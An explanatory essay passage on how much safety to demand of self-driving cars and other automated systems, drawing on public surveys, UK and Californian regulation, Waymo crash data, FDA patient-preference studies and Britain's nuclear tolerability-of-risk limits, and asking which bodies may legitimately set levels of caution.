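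Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. In a survey of 1,745 people, half answered questions about a self-driving taxi and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's early scenario begins. In a later experiment, 1,925 participants on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of American drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent.

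A newer British survey used a stricter comparison, a "competent and careful" human driver. In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, Suraci reports the answers of 1,000 people in December 2024. Only 3.7 percent would use a car slightly less safe than such a driver, while 36.8 percent would use an equally safe one, 56.5 percent a slightly safer one and about 75 percent a much safer one.

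All these answers are hypothetical, and most are about riding in a car, whereas a regulator has to decide whether to allow the cars at all. Passengers who want a safer car can wait for one, so the regulator need not hold every car to the standard of the most demanding passenger. But cyclists can't avoid the risk by waiting, because they share the road with whatever cars the regulator allows.

### Why would a safer car not be safe enough?

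Part of the demand that self-driving cars be much safer than average is rational for people who believe they drive well. The median respondent in the first American survey thought that 66 percent of accidents would not happen if everyone drove as they did. If the average driver's risk is 100, this person puts their own at 34. A self-driving car that is 10 percent safer than average has a risk of 90, so by their own estimate, switching to it would make them more than two and a half times as likely to crash. Even a risk-neutral person with this belief should insist on a car at least 66 percent safer than average.

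Most drivers can be safer than average, because a dangerous minority raises the average risk. If a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes, the other nine-tenths have about 56 percent of the average risk. But some drivers must overrate themselves. When Shariff and colleagues asked people to rank their own safety among American drivers, the median answer was safer than 76 percent of them, and no more than a quarter of drivers can rank that high.

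Correcting this belief did not reduce the demand. In the experiment, half of the participants learned that most people overrate their abilities. They then rated their driving about 12 points lower and asked for less safety from human drivers, but their requirement for self-driving cars did not change significantly. So people's opinion of their own driving probably explains less of the demand than the surveys suggest. It can't explain the gap between the safety people demand from machines and from human taxi drivers, since the passenger isn't driving in either case.

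Risk aversion can't explain that gap either, if passengers care only about their own safety and believe the numbers. Like the patients in the triage case, they should then choose whichever option is less likely to harm them, no matter how cautious they are.

Some passengers may not believe the stated risk. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had the average safety record of human drivers. The students accepted less risk from the car because they trusted its driving less, rather than out of fear. A student who distrusts the car may think its true risk is higher than stated, or may dislike being unsure what the risk is.

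Some people may consider certain deaths worse than others. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. They accepted nearly twice the total chance of failure to avoid a small chance of being hurt by something meant to protect them. People could react the same way when a self-driving car kills someone if the cars have been advertised as a safety device.

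Bystanders don't always want more caution than users. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews a 2018 study that found pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than drivers did. A pedestrian's own driving skill doesn't protect her from other people's cars, so even a car only 10 percent safer than average is usually an improvement for her, which may explain the finding.

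### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with the cars than without them. The transport secretary must turn these aims into a statement of safety principles and use it to decide which cars may drive themselves.

The UK government published a draft in June 2026 in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft requires the cars to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, the lowest level the Act allows. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence considered this unambitious for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. The government replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, that a draft international regulation uses the same one, and that asking for more would delay cars that could save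 lives. RAND made the same argument about delay, but with a less strict starting level of 10 percent better than average.

The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A car that crashes at the average rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober" (Goodall, 2021). The British draft therefore says any comparison should be with drivers who are unimpaired, paying attention and following the rules.

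But it contains no numerical target. The government argues that small trials can't produce enough data to test whether a car meets one, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to release it. Officials will instead look at how a car behaves, such as whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather, and assume that careful behaviour leads to safe results.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, where 84 people discussed the "careful and competent" standard. The share who considered it a reasonable benchmark rose from 38 percent in a survey before the workshops to 73 percent afterwards. People accepted it once they understood that it meant better than average. The researchers acknowledge that a chart presenting it as a "golden standard" may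 also have increased support. Participants wanted the government to set the standard and distrusted manufacturers' safety claims.

Participants disagreed about how strict the "careful and competent" standard was. One thought half of British drivers met it, while others wanted it to mean the top 5 percent. Most drivers thought the description fitted the majority of people on the road, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so. People who support the same wording can therefore want very different levels of risk, and the transport secretary will have to choose between those levels for each car.

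One of the ten draft principles also requires that a self-driving car not disproportionately increase the risk to any group. A car that prevented 100 deaths among passengers but caused 10 more among cyclists could fail this requirement, even though it would reduce deaths overall. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* similarly brings legal and ethical questions into the decision about whether a car is safe enough.

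The principles are not yet final. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was open until 9 September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

### San Francisco's objection and the Cruise accident

In California, the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run cars without a driver, and the state Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge passengers. Cities can object to these decisions but can't veto them.

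In August 2023, the commission voted three to one to let Waymo, Google's sister company, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, offer paid rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had asked for a slower expansion and more data. Its fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews, such as by blocking a fire engine. The companies pointed to their low crash rates. The two sides were counting different harms, since a car that blocks a fire engine doesn't add to the crash rate, even though the delay could kill someone in a burning building.

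On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country and recalled 950 of them to change the software. It later admitted giving federal regulators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

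A risk-neutral regulator could have suspended Cruise for the misleading report alone, even though a single injury barely changes a crash rate. A regulator that depends on a company's reports has to reconsider all of them once it finds that one was misleading. The suspension therefore doesn't necessarily show extreme caution. The accident also didn't cause the general backlash that Kalra feared, since Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

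San Francisco's residents now seem fairly positive about self-driving cars. In a 2026 poll of 1,077 registered voters in the city, reported by Mass Transit, 42 percent called the cars a good thing, 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings. In a national survey of 8,567 people, the TBD National Center found that those who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely to feel comfortable walking or cycling near one, though this doesn't prove that riding in the cars reassures people.

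### What does the crash record show?

Waymo has the largest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo itself compares its crashes with its estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. The totals below are calculated from the crash reductions it reports.

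| Type of crash | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |

Because there were only three serious crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Even 85 percent is far above RAND's starting level of 10 percent. The reduction in airbag crashes also exceeds the fourfold to fivefold improvement that people in China and South Korea implicitly asked for, although it falls far short of their literal limits. Even if careful and competent drivers had only half as many crashes as average drivers, Waymo would still have had about 64 percent fewer airbag crashes than they would.

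Outsiders have checked some of this. The British consultation paper cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo and a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 92 percent fewer injury claims, though Waymo supplied the data for that too. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. Zipper (2026) is sceptical of enthusiasts who imply that rules holding back self-driving cars are effectively killing people. Waymo's record is also not evidence of how safe another company's cars are.

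Deaths are much harder to assess than injuries. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) considers how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. The answer is 275 million miles. American drivers kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles, so they would kill three on average over that distance and would have only a 5 percent chance of killing nobody. Driving that far non-stop would take 100 cars more than 12 years and 10,000 cars about six weeks. Waymo has now driven almost as far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a man in another car.

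Waymo's cars became much safer than average, at least on mapped city streets, without the wide deployment that Kalra and Groves expected them to need to improve. Waymo's total mileage is less than 0.01 percent of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. A regulator who had insisted on a high standard before allowing large fleets would therefore have slowed the cars' improvement less than RAND's model suggests. The rest of RAND's argument still holds, because people die every year that much safer cars remain rare.

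### Who decided?

In Britain, Parliament chose the standard's wording, and the transport secretary will decide what it requires of each car. In California, state agencies overruled the city whose streets were most affected, and one of them reversed its decision about Cruise within months. In Texas, the companies have more control. FOX 4's *Poll* reports that a 2025 law requires the state's motor vehicle department to authorise the cars, but companies can certify for themselves that they meet the requirements. In the same report, 73 percent of those polled in Austin said Tesla should not operate its Robotaxi service there. The campaign group SAVE-US counts at least 14 Robotaxi crashes in 800,000 miles, but this can't be compared with Waymo's figures without knowing how serious the crashes were.

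None of these authorities simply adopted the level of safety that people ask for in surveys, which was probably sensible, because ordinary driving would not meet it either. But the public and the city did provide information that the companies' figures lacked. Firefighters recorded harms that no crash database included, and non-drivers in the British workshops had a lower opinion of human driving than drivers did.

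### Systems without a crash record

Self-driving cars are unusually easy to assess. Companies can count miles, police and insurers record crashes, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison. A hospital that buys triage software may never learn that a patient died because the software ranked her too low, and it may have no reliable record of how often nurses make the same mistake. To assess such systems, somebody has to start recording the existing method's failures before the new one is in use. The blocked fire engines are a reason to ask the people exposed to a system which failures to record.

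Even an excellent crash record is weak evidence about correlated failures, in which many cars fail at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at the same time. Stalled cars cause few injuries, but a fault that made a whole fleet speed up could cause thousands in a day. The British draft leaves hacking and software updates, two likely causes of such a fault, to other parts of the rules.

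Suppose human drivers in some region would kill 100 people a year. Self-driving cars would kill 10 in a normal year, but each year there is a 5 percent chance that a fault spreads through the fleet and they kill 1,000. They would average 59.5 deaths a year, so a risk-neutral regulator should allow them. A regulator with a k of 2 would score them at −106.5, compared with −100 for human drivers, and keep the human drivers. The first ten years of crash data would have a 60 percent chance of including no bad year. The data would then show 90 percent fewer deaths than with human drivers, the same as for cars without the fault.

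## Who may legitimately set the level of caution, and by what procedure?

Two regulators who agree on the chance of a fleet-wide fault can still disagree about whether to allow self-driving cars. If both have reasonable risk attitudes, more crash data won't show which one is right, and whoever decides will overrule many people who would have chosen differently. Those people need some other reason to accept the decision, such as that a suitable body made it by a fair procedure.

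### Six tests of legitimacy

A body that sets a level of caution needs authority over the people affected. A company's customers can go elsewhere, but a patient in an ambulance is subject to the level the hospital uses whether or not she agrees with it. People she can vote out, or officials who answer to them, should therefore set that level.

People who bear the risk need a say in setting the limit, because they suffer if it is wrong and often know about harms that nobody else counts, as San Francisco's firefighters did. They should not have a veto, because that would let the most cautious resident decide for everyone.

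The body also has to understand the options it is choosing between. If a committee didn't know that one update can reach every hospital on the same day, it would see the variable triage system as a slightly safer version of the steady one.

Its members should be free of conflicts of interest. This excludes anyone who profits from a risk that falls on someone else, such as a developer whose contract caps the compensation it pays at ten harms a year. Patients should still be consulted, because they have an interest in the outcome.

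The body should publish the limit and the reasons for it. If a regulator rejects the variable system, patients and developers need to know whether it did so because it expects more bad years than the developer does or because it gives a bad year extra weight. They can use failure records to dispute the first reason, but not the second.

Finally, someone must be able to revise the limit as evidence and attitudes change. They should have to explain each revision, because AI companies have sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

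The table gives a rough judgment of how six kinds of body usually do on these tests.

| Body | Authority | Voice for those at risk | Competence | Independence | Public reasons | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislature | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong | Slow |
| Regulator | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Standards body | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial | Slow |
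| Company | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Expert panel | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Citizens' assembly | Weak | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak |

A legislature has the clearest authority, but it can't set error limits for thousands of products. A majority that gains from a technology can also outvote the few people exposed to its risks. Regulators act under the legislature's mandate and employ specialists, and Koessler and colleagues consider them the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. But regulators depend on companies for much of their data.

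Companies and standards committees know the products best, but the companies profit from selling them and employ many of the committee members. Expert panels may be more independent. Their members can estimate how often an update will fail, but that ability gives them no special claim to decide how much of that risk patients should bear.

In a citizens' assembly, organisers select ordinary people, usually by lot, to study a question and make recommendations. The members have time to learn and usually have no commercial interest in the outcome. But their recommendations are not binding, and most assemblies dissolve before anyone finds out whether their advice worked.

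### What do AI experts think?

Experts mostly reject the idea that companies or governments should decide alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts from the OECD's network of AI experts and from universities, research institutes and AI companies. In the autumn of 2024, they asked these experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished.

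| Statement | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| The people most affected should have input | 1.04 |
| The public should have input | 0.66 |
| Risk thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
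| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The panels in the survey would include governments, AI companies, academics, civil society and affected people. Including companies is hard to reconcile with the high score for conflicts of interest, because they would help set limits on their own products. A panel could reduce the problem by letting companies give evidence but not vote.

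The score of −0.02 was for a statement about the risks people seem to accept when they do things like driving, which economists call revealed preferences. It does not show indifference to what people want, because someone could doubt that driving is a good guide to AI and still want to ask people directly. Expert opinion scored 0.63 as a basis for risk thresholds, thresholds from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59, so no method had strong support.

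Where the respondents worked may have affected their answers. About a quarter were academics, and academic and research institutions got the highest score of any source of input, 1.43. Respondents from the private sector were much less supportive of requiring companies to tell an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold, scoring it 0.5 compared with 1.33 among other respondents.

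Some respondents warned that the public, including the people most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. This is a good reason to have specialists estimate the probabilities, but a weaker reason to let them set the level of caution, because a patient who can't estimate the chance of a faulty update can still say what chance she would accept.

### How American regulators ask patients

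The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a survey of this kind in deciding to approve the Maestro system, an implant that sends electrical signals to a nerve in the abdomen to help people with severe obesity lose weight. In a trial that FDA (2015) summarises, surgeons gave 162 people a working device and 77 people one that did nothing. After a year, the first group had lost 24.4 percent of their excess weight and the second 15.9 percent. The difference of 8.5 percentage points missed the trial's target of 10.

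The device also missed a second target for effectiveness, but it met the one for safety. Serious problems related to the device or its implantation affected 3.7 percent of patients, below the limit of 15 percent. A regulator who applied the targets strictly would have rejected the device, but most of an advisory panel supported approval, and the FDA approved it in January 2015. According to The Hospitalist, the agency cited the panel's advice, the trial and its own survey of patients.

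For the survey, researchers asked more than 500 obese adults to choose between imaginary weight-loss devices. The devices differed in how much weight a patient would lose, how long the loss would last, the risk of death, side effects, the type of surgery and limits on diet. With enough of these choices, the researchers could estimate the highest risk of death a patient would accept for a given weight loss, and what share of patients would prefer a device to their present situation.

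According to RTI International, a research institute that worked on the survey, the more risk-tolerant patients would accept a device with a 0.01 percent risk of death if they lost about 10 percent of their body weight and kept it off for five years. Other patients would want a larger benefit.

The Maestro trial only partly met that condition. If excess weight means weight above a body mass index of 25, a patient with an index of 40 who lost 24.4 percent of her excess weight lost about 9 percent of her body weight. But patients with the inactive device lost about 6 percent, so the working device added only about 3 percentage points. The trial also had good data for only one year, and it was too small to establish the risk of death. A device that killed one patient in 1,000 would have an 85 percent chance of killing none of the 162 patients.

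The survey doesn't separate risk attitude from values either. A patient who accepts a high risk of death may be bold, or she may find obesity very hard to live with. FDA doesn't need to separate them, because the patient bears the risk herself and either is a good reason for her to choose the device.

*Patient Preference Information* (FDA, 2016) explains how the agency uses evidence of patients' preferences when it reviews medical devices. FDA counts it in a device's favor if a significant number of reasonable and well-informed patients would accept its risks for its benefits. These patients don't have to be a majority, because the others don't have to use the device. FDA can limit approval to a group for whom the benefits outweigh the risks, and can require labels or decision aids that help patients choose. If the risk is unreasonable for every group FDA can define, the agency refuses approval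 whatever patients say.

In *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* (2016), Ho, Saha and colleagues write that preference studies supplement evidence about safety but don't replace it. These studies generally can't predict what an individual patient will want, they note, so a doctor still has to ask each patient.

The FDA's method would suit an AI system that reads breast scans and adapts its alarm to each patient. It suits triage software less well, because a hospital has to use one system for everyone. A survey could still measure how patients' attitudes vary, but someone would have to combine those attitudes.

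Patient preference studies have spread unevenly. According to *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies*, American regulators could name several decisions that took patients' preferences into account, while European regulators said that companies seldom submit such studies. Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025) designed a more recent study, *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, to inform the FDA's decisions about artificial legs.

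### Where Britain's limits of tolerable risk came from

People who live near a nuclear power station can't each decline its risks, so British regulators needed another way to decide how much risk to allow. In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield reported on a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B station. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites, publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Until then, experts had mostly discussed such questions among themselves.

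The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). It gives four annual risks of death and explains where each came from.

| Annual risk of death | What HSE used it for | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear | About the highest risk that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
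| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | A proposal from a second public inquiry, into Hinkley Point |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of being electrocuted at home |

HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk to get some benefit, provided someone controls it and keeps reducing it where practicable. They accept a risk if they are content to leave it more or less as it is.

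The limits for workers and the public rest largely on revealed preferences, the basis that the AI experts were neutral about. This is a weak basis for the workers' limit, because a miner with no other job to go to may put up with a 1 in 1,000 risk without thinking it reasonable. HSE also used judgment, not calculation, to make the public's limit ten times stricter, but it published that judgment so other people could challenge it.

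Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, did challenge it. He proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public, which HSE adopted for new nuclear stations while keeping 1 in 10,000 for industry in general. He also proposed an average limit of 1 in 5,000 for workers at a plant, but HSE declined to make that a standard because an operator could change the average by counting more or fewer temporary staff. HSE published all the public comments on the first version.

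A limit on each person's risk doesn't restrict how many people a single accident can kill. A plant with 1,000 neighbours could expose each of them to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk by killing one of them every ten years on average, or by killing all of them once in 10,000 years. HSE therefore considered large accidents separately. It looked at risks Britain already tolerated, such as a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that an extreme tide would overtop the Thames Barrier. In 1988 it concluded that the risk from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable if an accident that eventually killed 100 to 1,000 people happened once in 10,000 years.

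By 1992, HSE thought it difficult or impossible to fix the size of a future programme, since governments would consider stations one at a time. It preferred to limit the risk from each plant. Limiting only the risk from each model would be dangerous with AI. If a regulator allowed each of 50 models a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, the yearly chance of at least one model causing a disaster could be as high as 1 in 200.

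The British procedure does fairly well on the six tests. Employers, employees, local authorities and the public had representatives on the commission that oversaw HSE, but the law barred the commission from directing HSE in particular licensing cases. Interested groups could therefore influence general policy without deciding whether their own plant got a licence. HSE left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. ONR, the present nuclear regulator, still uses the tolerability approach.

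### Can a citizens' assembly choose a level of risk?

HSE invited comments from anyone, which favours people with time and strong opinions. An assembly can include people who would never write to a regulator. *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports on a jury of 24 people, representative of Ireland's population, who considered AI in healthcare from September to December 2024. Their 25 recommendations included strong legislation, and their central belief was that AI should always work alongside humans.

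A hospital could use that belief to reject software that sorts patients without a nurse. But the belief doesn't help the hospital choose between the steady and the variable system, because nurses operate both. The British workshops on self-driving cars came closer to setting a level of risk, but the participants were reacting to a standard that was already in law, and they disagreed about how strict it was.

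Organisers could get a more usable answer by showing an assembly simulated records of both triage systems and asking what yearly chance of a 60-harm year it would accept in exchange for only 2 harms in other years. A risk-neutral member who counts harms equally would accept up to 13.8 percent, and one with a k of 2 would accept up to about 7.2 percent. A regulator could write either figure into a rule, and the members' reasons would help to show whether they were weighing the harms differently or being cautious.

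A small assembly may leave out the people most at risk. A random draw of 24 people has an 8 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, such as patients who need an interpreter. Organisers can reserve places for such groups or run a larger survey alongside the assembly. In French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combined an assembly of 40 citizens, who made 20 proposals, with a survey of 734 residents.

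Governments can also ignore calls to hold an assembly. RTÉ reports that an Irish parliamentary committee used its first interim report to call for a national citizens' assembly on AI. The committee repeated the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An assembly would have more influence if the government promised beforehand to accept or reject each recommendation publicly and give reasons, as HSE did with Barnes's proposals.

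### Blame, framing and capture

Even a regulator with a good procedure may be too cautious, because the public notices the victims of an approved product more easily than the people a rejected product would have saved. Suppose a new diagnostic system will either save 100 lives or cause 100 deaths. A risk-neutral regulator who counts lives equally should approve it if the chance that it is harmful is below 50 percent. But if the regulator gets only a tenth as much blame for each life lost through rejection as for each death caused by approval, a regulator who wants to minimize blame will approve it only if that chance is below about 9 percent. Risk aversion alone would produce the same threshold only with a k of about 7.3, far above Buchak's limit for reasonable caution.

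One remedy is to make regulators estimate and publish the harm that a rejection or delay will cause. Preference studies also help, by giving officials a public reason to approve a product that patients want, as with Maestro. According to *The value of quantitative patient preferences in regulatory benefit-risk assessment*, researchers can also use these studies to compare patients' risk tolerance with regulators'. Officials would have to explain a large gap, though it wouldn't prove that they fear blame. The pressure on officials doesn't always favour caution, as the Pentagon's monthly reports on deployment speed show.

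Critics of public involvement also point out that people's answers change with the wording. The FDA cites an experiment in which more people chose surgery when they heard that 90 percent of patients survive it than when they heard that 10 percent die. The agency recommends giving both versions, using absolute numbers and pictures, and testing whether participants understood the question and answered consistently. If an assembly still accepted a 10 percent chance of a bad year with one wording and 6 percent with the other, a regulator could treat the two figures as a range and explain why it chose a particular point in that range. Leaving the public out wouldn't solve the problem, because officials and experts also have to read the risks in some wording.

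Companies may capture the process less visibly. Submitting a preference study to FDA is voluntary, so a manufacturer could run several surveys and submit only the one whose patients accept the most risk. Device companies also helped write the framework that Ho and colleagues describe, through a partnership with FDA and patient groups that is partly funded by members' dues. Their involvement doesn't make the methods wrong, but regulators should require companies to register each study before it starts, and should sometimes fund studies themselves, as FDA did for obesity devices.

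### People who bear the risk in other countries

National procedures leave out people abroad. HSE noted that an accident at some French reactors could in principle affect southern Britain, but it couldn't include those reactors in its estimates. People in southern England had no vote on them, however carefully HSE consulted them about British reactors.

A frontier model can create the same problem for the whole world. Suppose a country with 4 percent of the world's population gets all the benefits of a model, while the danger falls evenly on everyone. A risk-neutral legislature that counted only its own citizens would accept a risk 25 times as high as one that counted everybody. Consulting more of its citizens wouldn't correct this, because the gap comes from their interests: they get all the benefits and bear only 4 percent of the danger.

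The simplest partial remedy is for a legislature to count a death abroad the same as one at home when it sets its limits. It could also give foreign regulators access to safety evidence and time to object before a release. Connected by Data goes further and sets out five possible forms for citizens' assemblies on AI, drawing on the idea of a global assembly. In one, citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports. Such an assembly could expose a country that ignored foreign victims, but without a treaty nobody would have to follow its advice.

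### One level for everyone, or choice within limits?

A regulator could set one level of caution for every use of a system, which is simple to test and enforce and gives everyone the same protection. But this overrides many people's preferences for no good reason when each person's setting affects only that person. With a single alarm threshold for breast scans, for example, some women would get a recommendation for a biopsy they don't want, while others would get no recommendation for a biopsy they would want.

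In a mixed arrangement, the public authority sets outer limits, users choose within them, and bystanders who are harmed receive compensation. Imagine a self-driving taxi with four settings:

| Setting | Average trip | Injuries to passengers per million trips | Injuries to others per million trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle | 25 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Standard | 20 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| Brisk | 18 minutes | 4 | 1 |
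| Fast | 16 minutes | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the authority allows at most 5 injuries to passengers and 2 to others. Passengers can then choose any setting except "fast". They may accept more danger for themselves to save two minutes but can't impose it on cyclists. If each injury to someone outside the taxi costs $500,000 to compensate, a charge of 50 cents a trip would cover the remaining harm. This would compensate cyclists for a risk they didn't choose, though money can't make up for a death.

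Letting users choose a setting does not protect them from a fault in an update that reaches every taxi. The gentle setting would fail along with the others, so the authority has to set a single limit on correlated failures for the whole fleet. The same is true of triage software and of frontier models that could cause a catastrophe.

The experts' score of −0.03 for a joint arrangement doesn't apply to this proposal, because in the version they rated, companies would choose within the government's limits. Elsewhere in the survey, Schuett and colleagues found more support for the British structure. A threshold for unacceptable risk scored 1.25, and a duty to keep reducing risks below that threshold unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate scored 0.90.

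A legislature could set limits on risks to bystanders and risks of disaster after hearing from an assembly, and a regulator could turn those limits into tests. Preference studies could determine which settings to offer. Developers would remain free to choose the safeguards, since they have the expertise.

Letting passengers choose the setting has two weaknesses that a single level avoids. Many passengers will never change the setting, so whoever picks the default will choose the level of caution for most trips. A taxi company that earns more from shorter trips would have a reason to pick "brisk", so the regulator should set the default too. And if the company charged more for the gentle setting because it takes longer, poorer passengers might choose the brisk one to save money, so their choices would be weak evidence of how much risk they were willing to accept.
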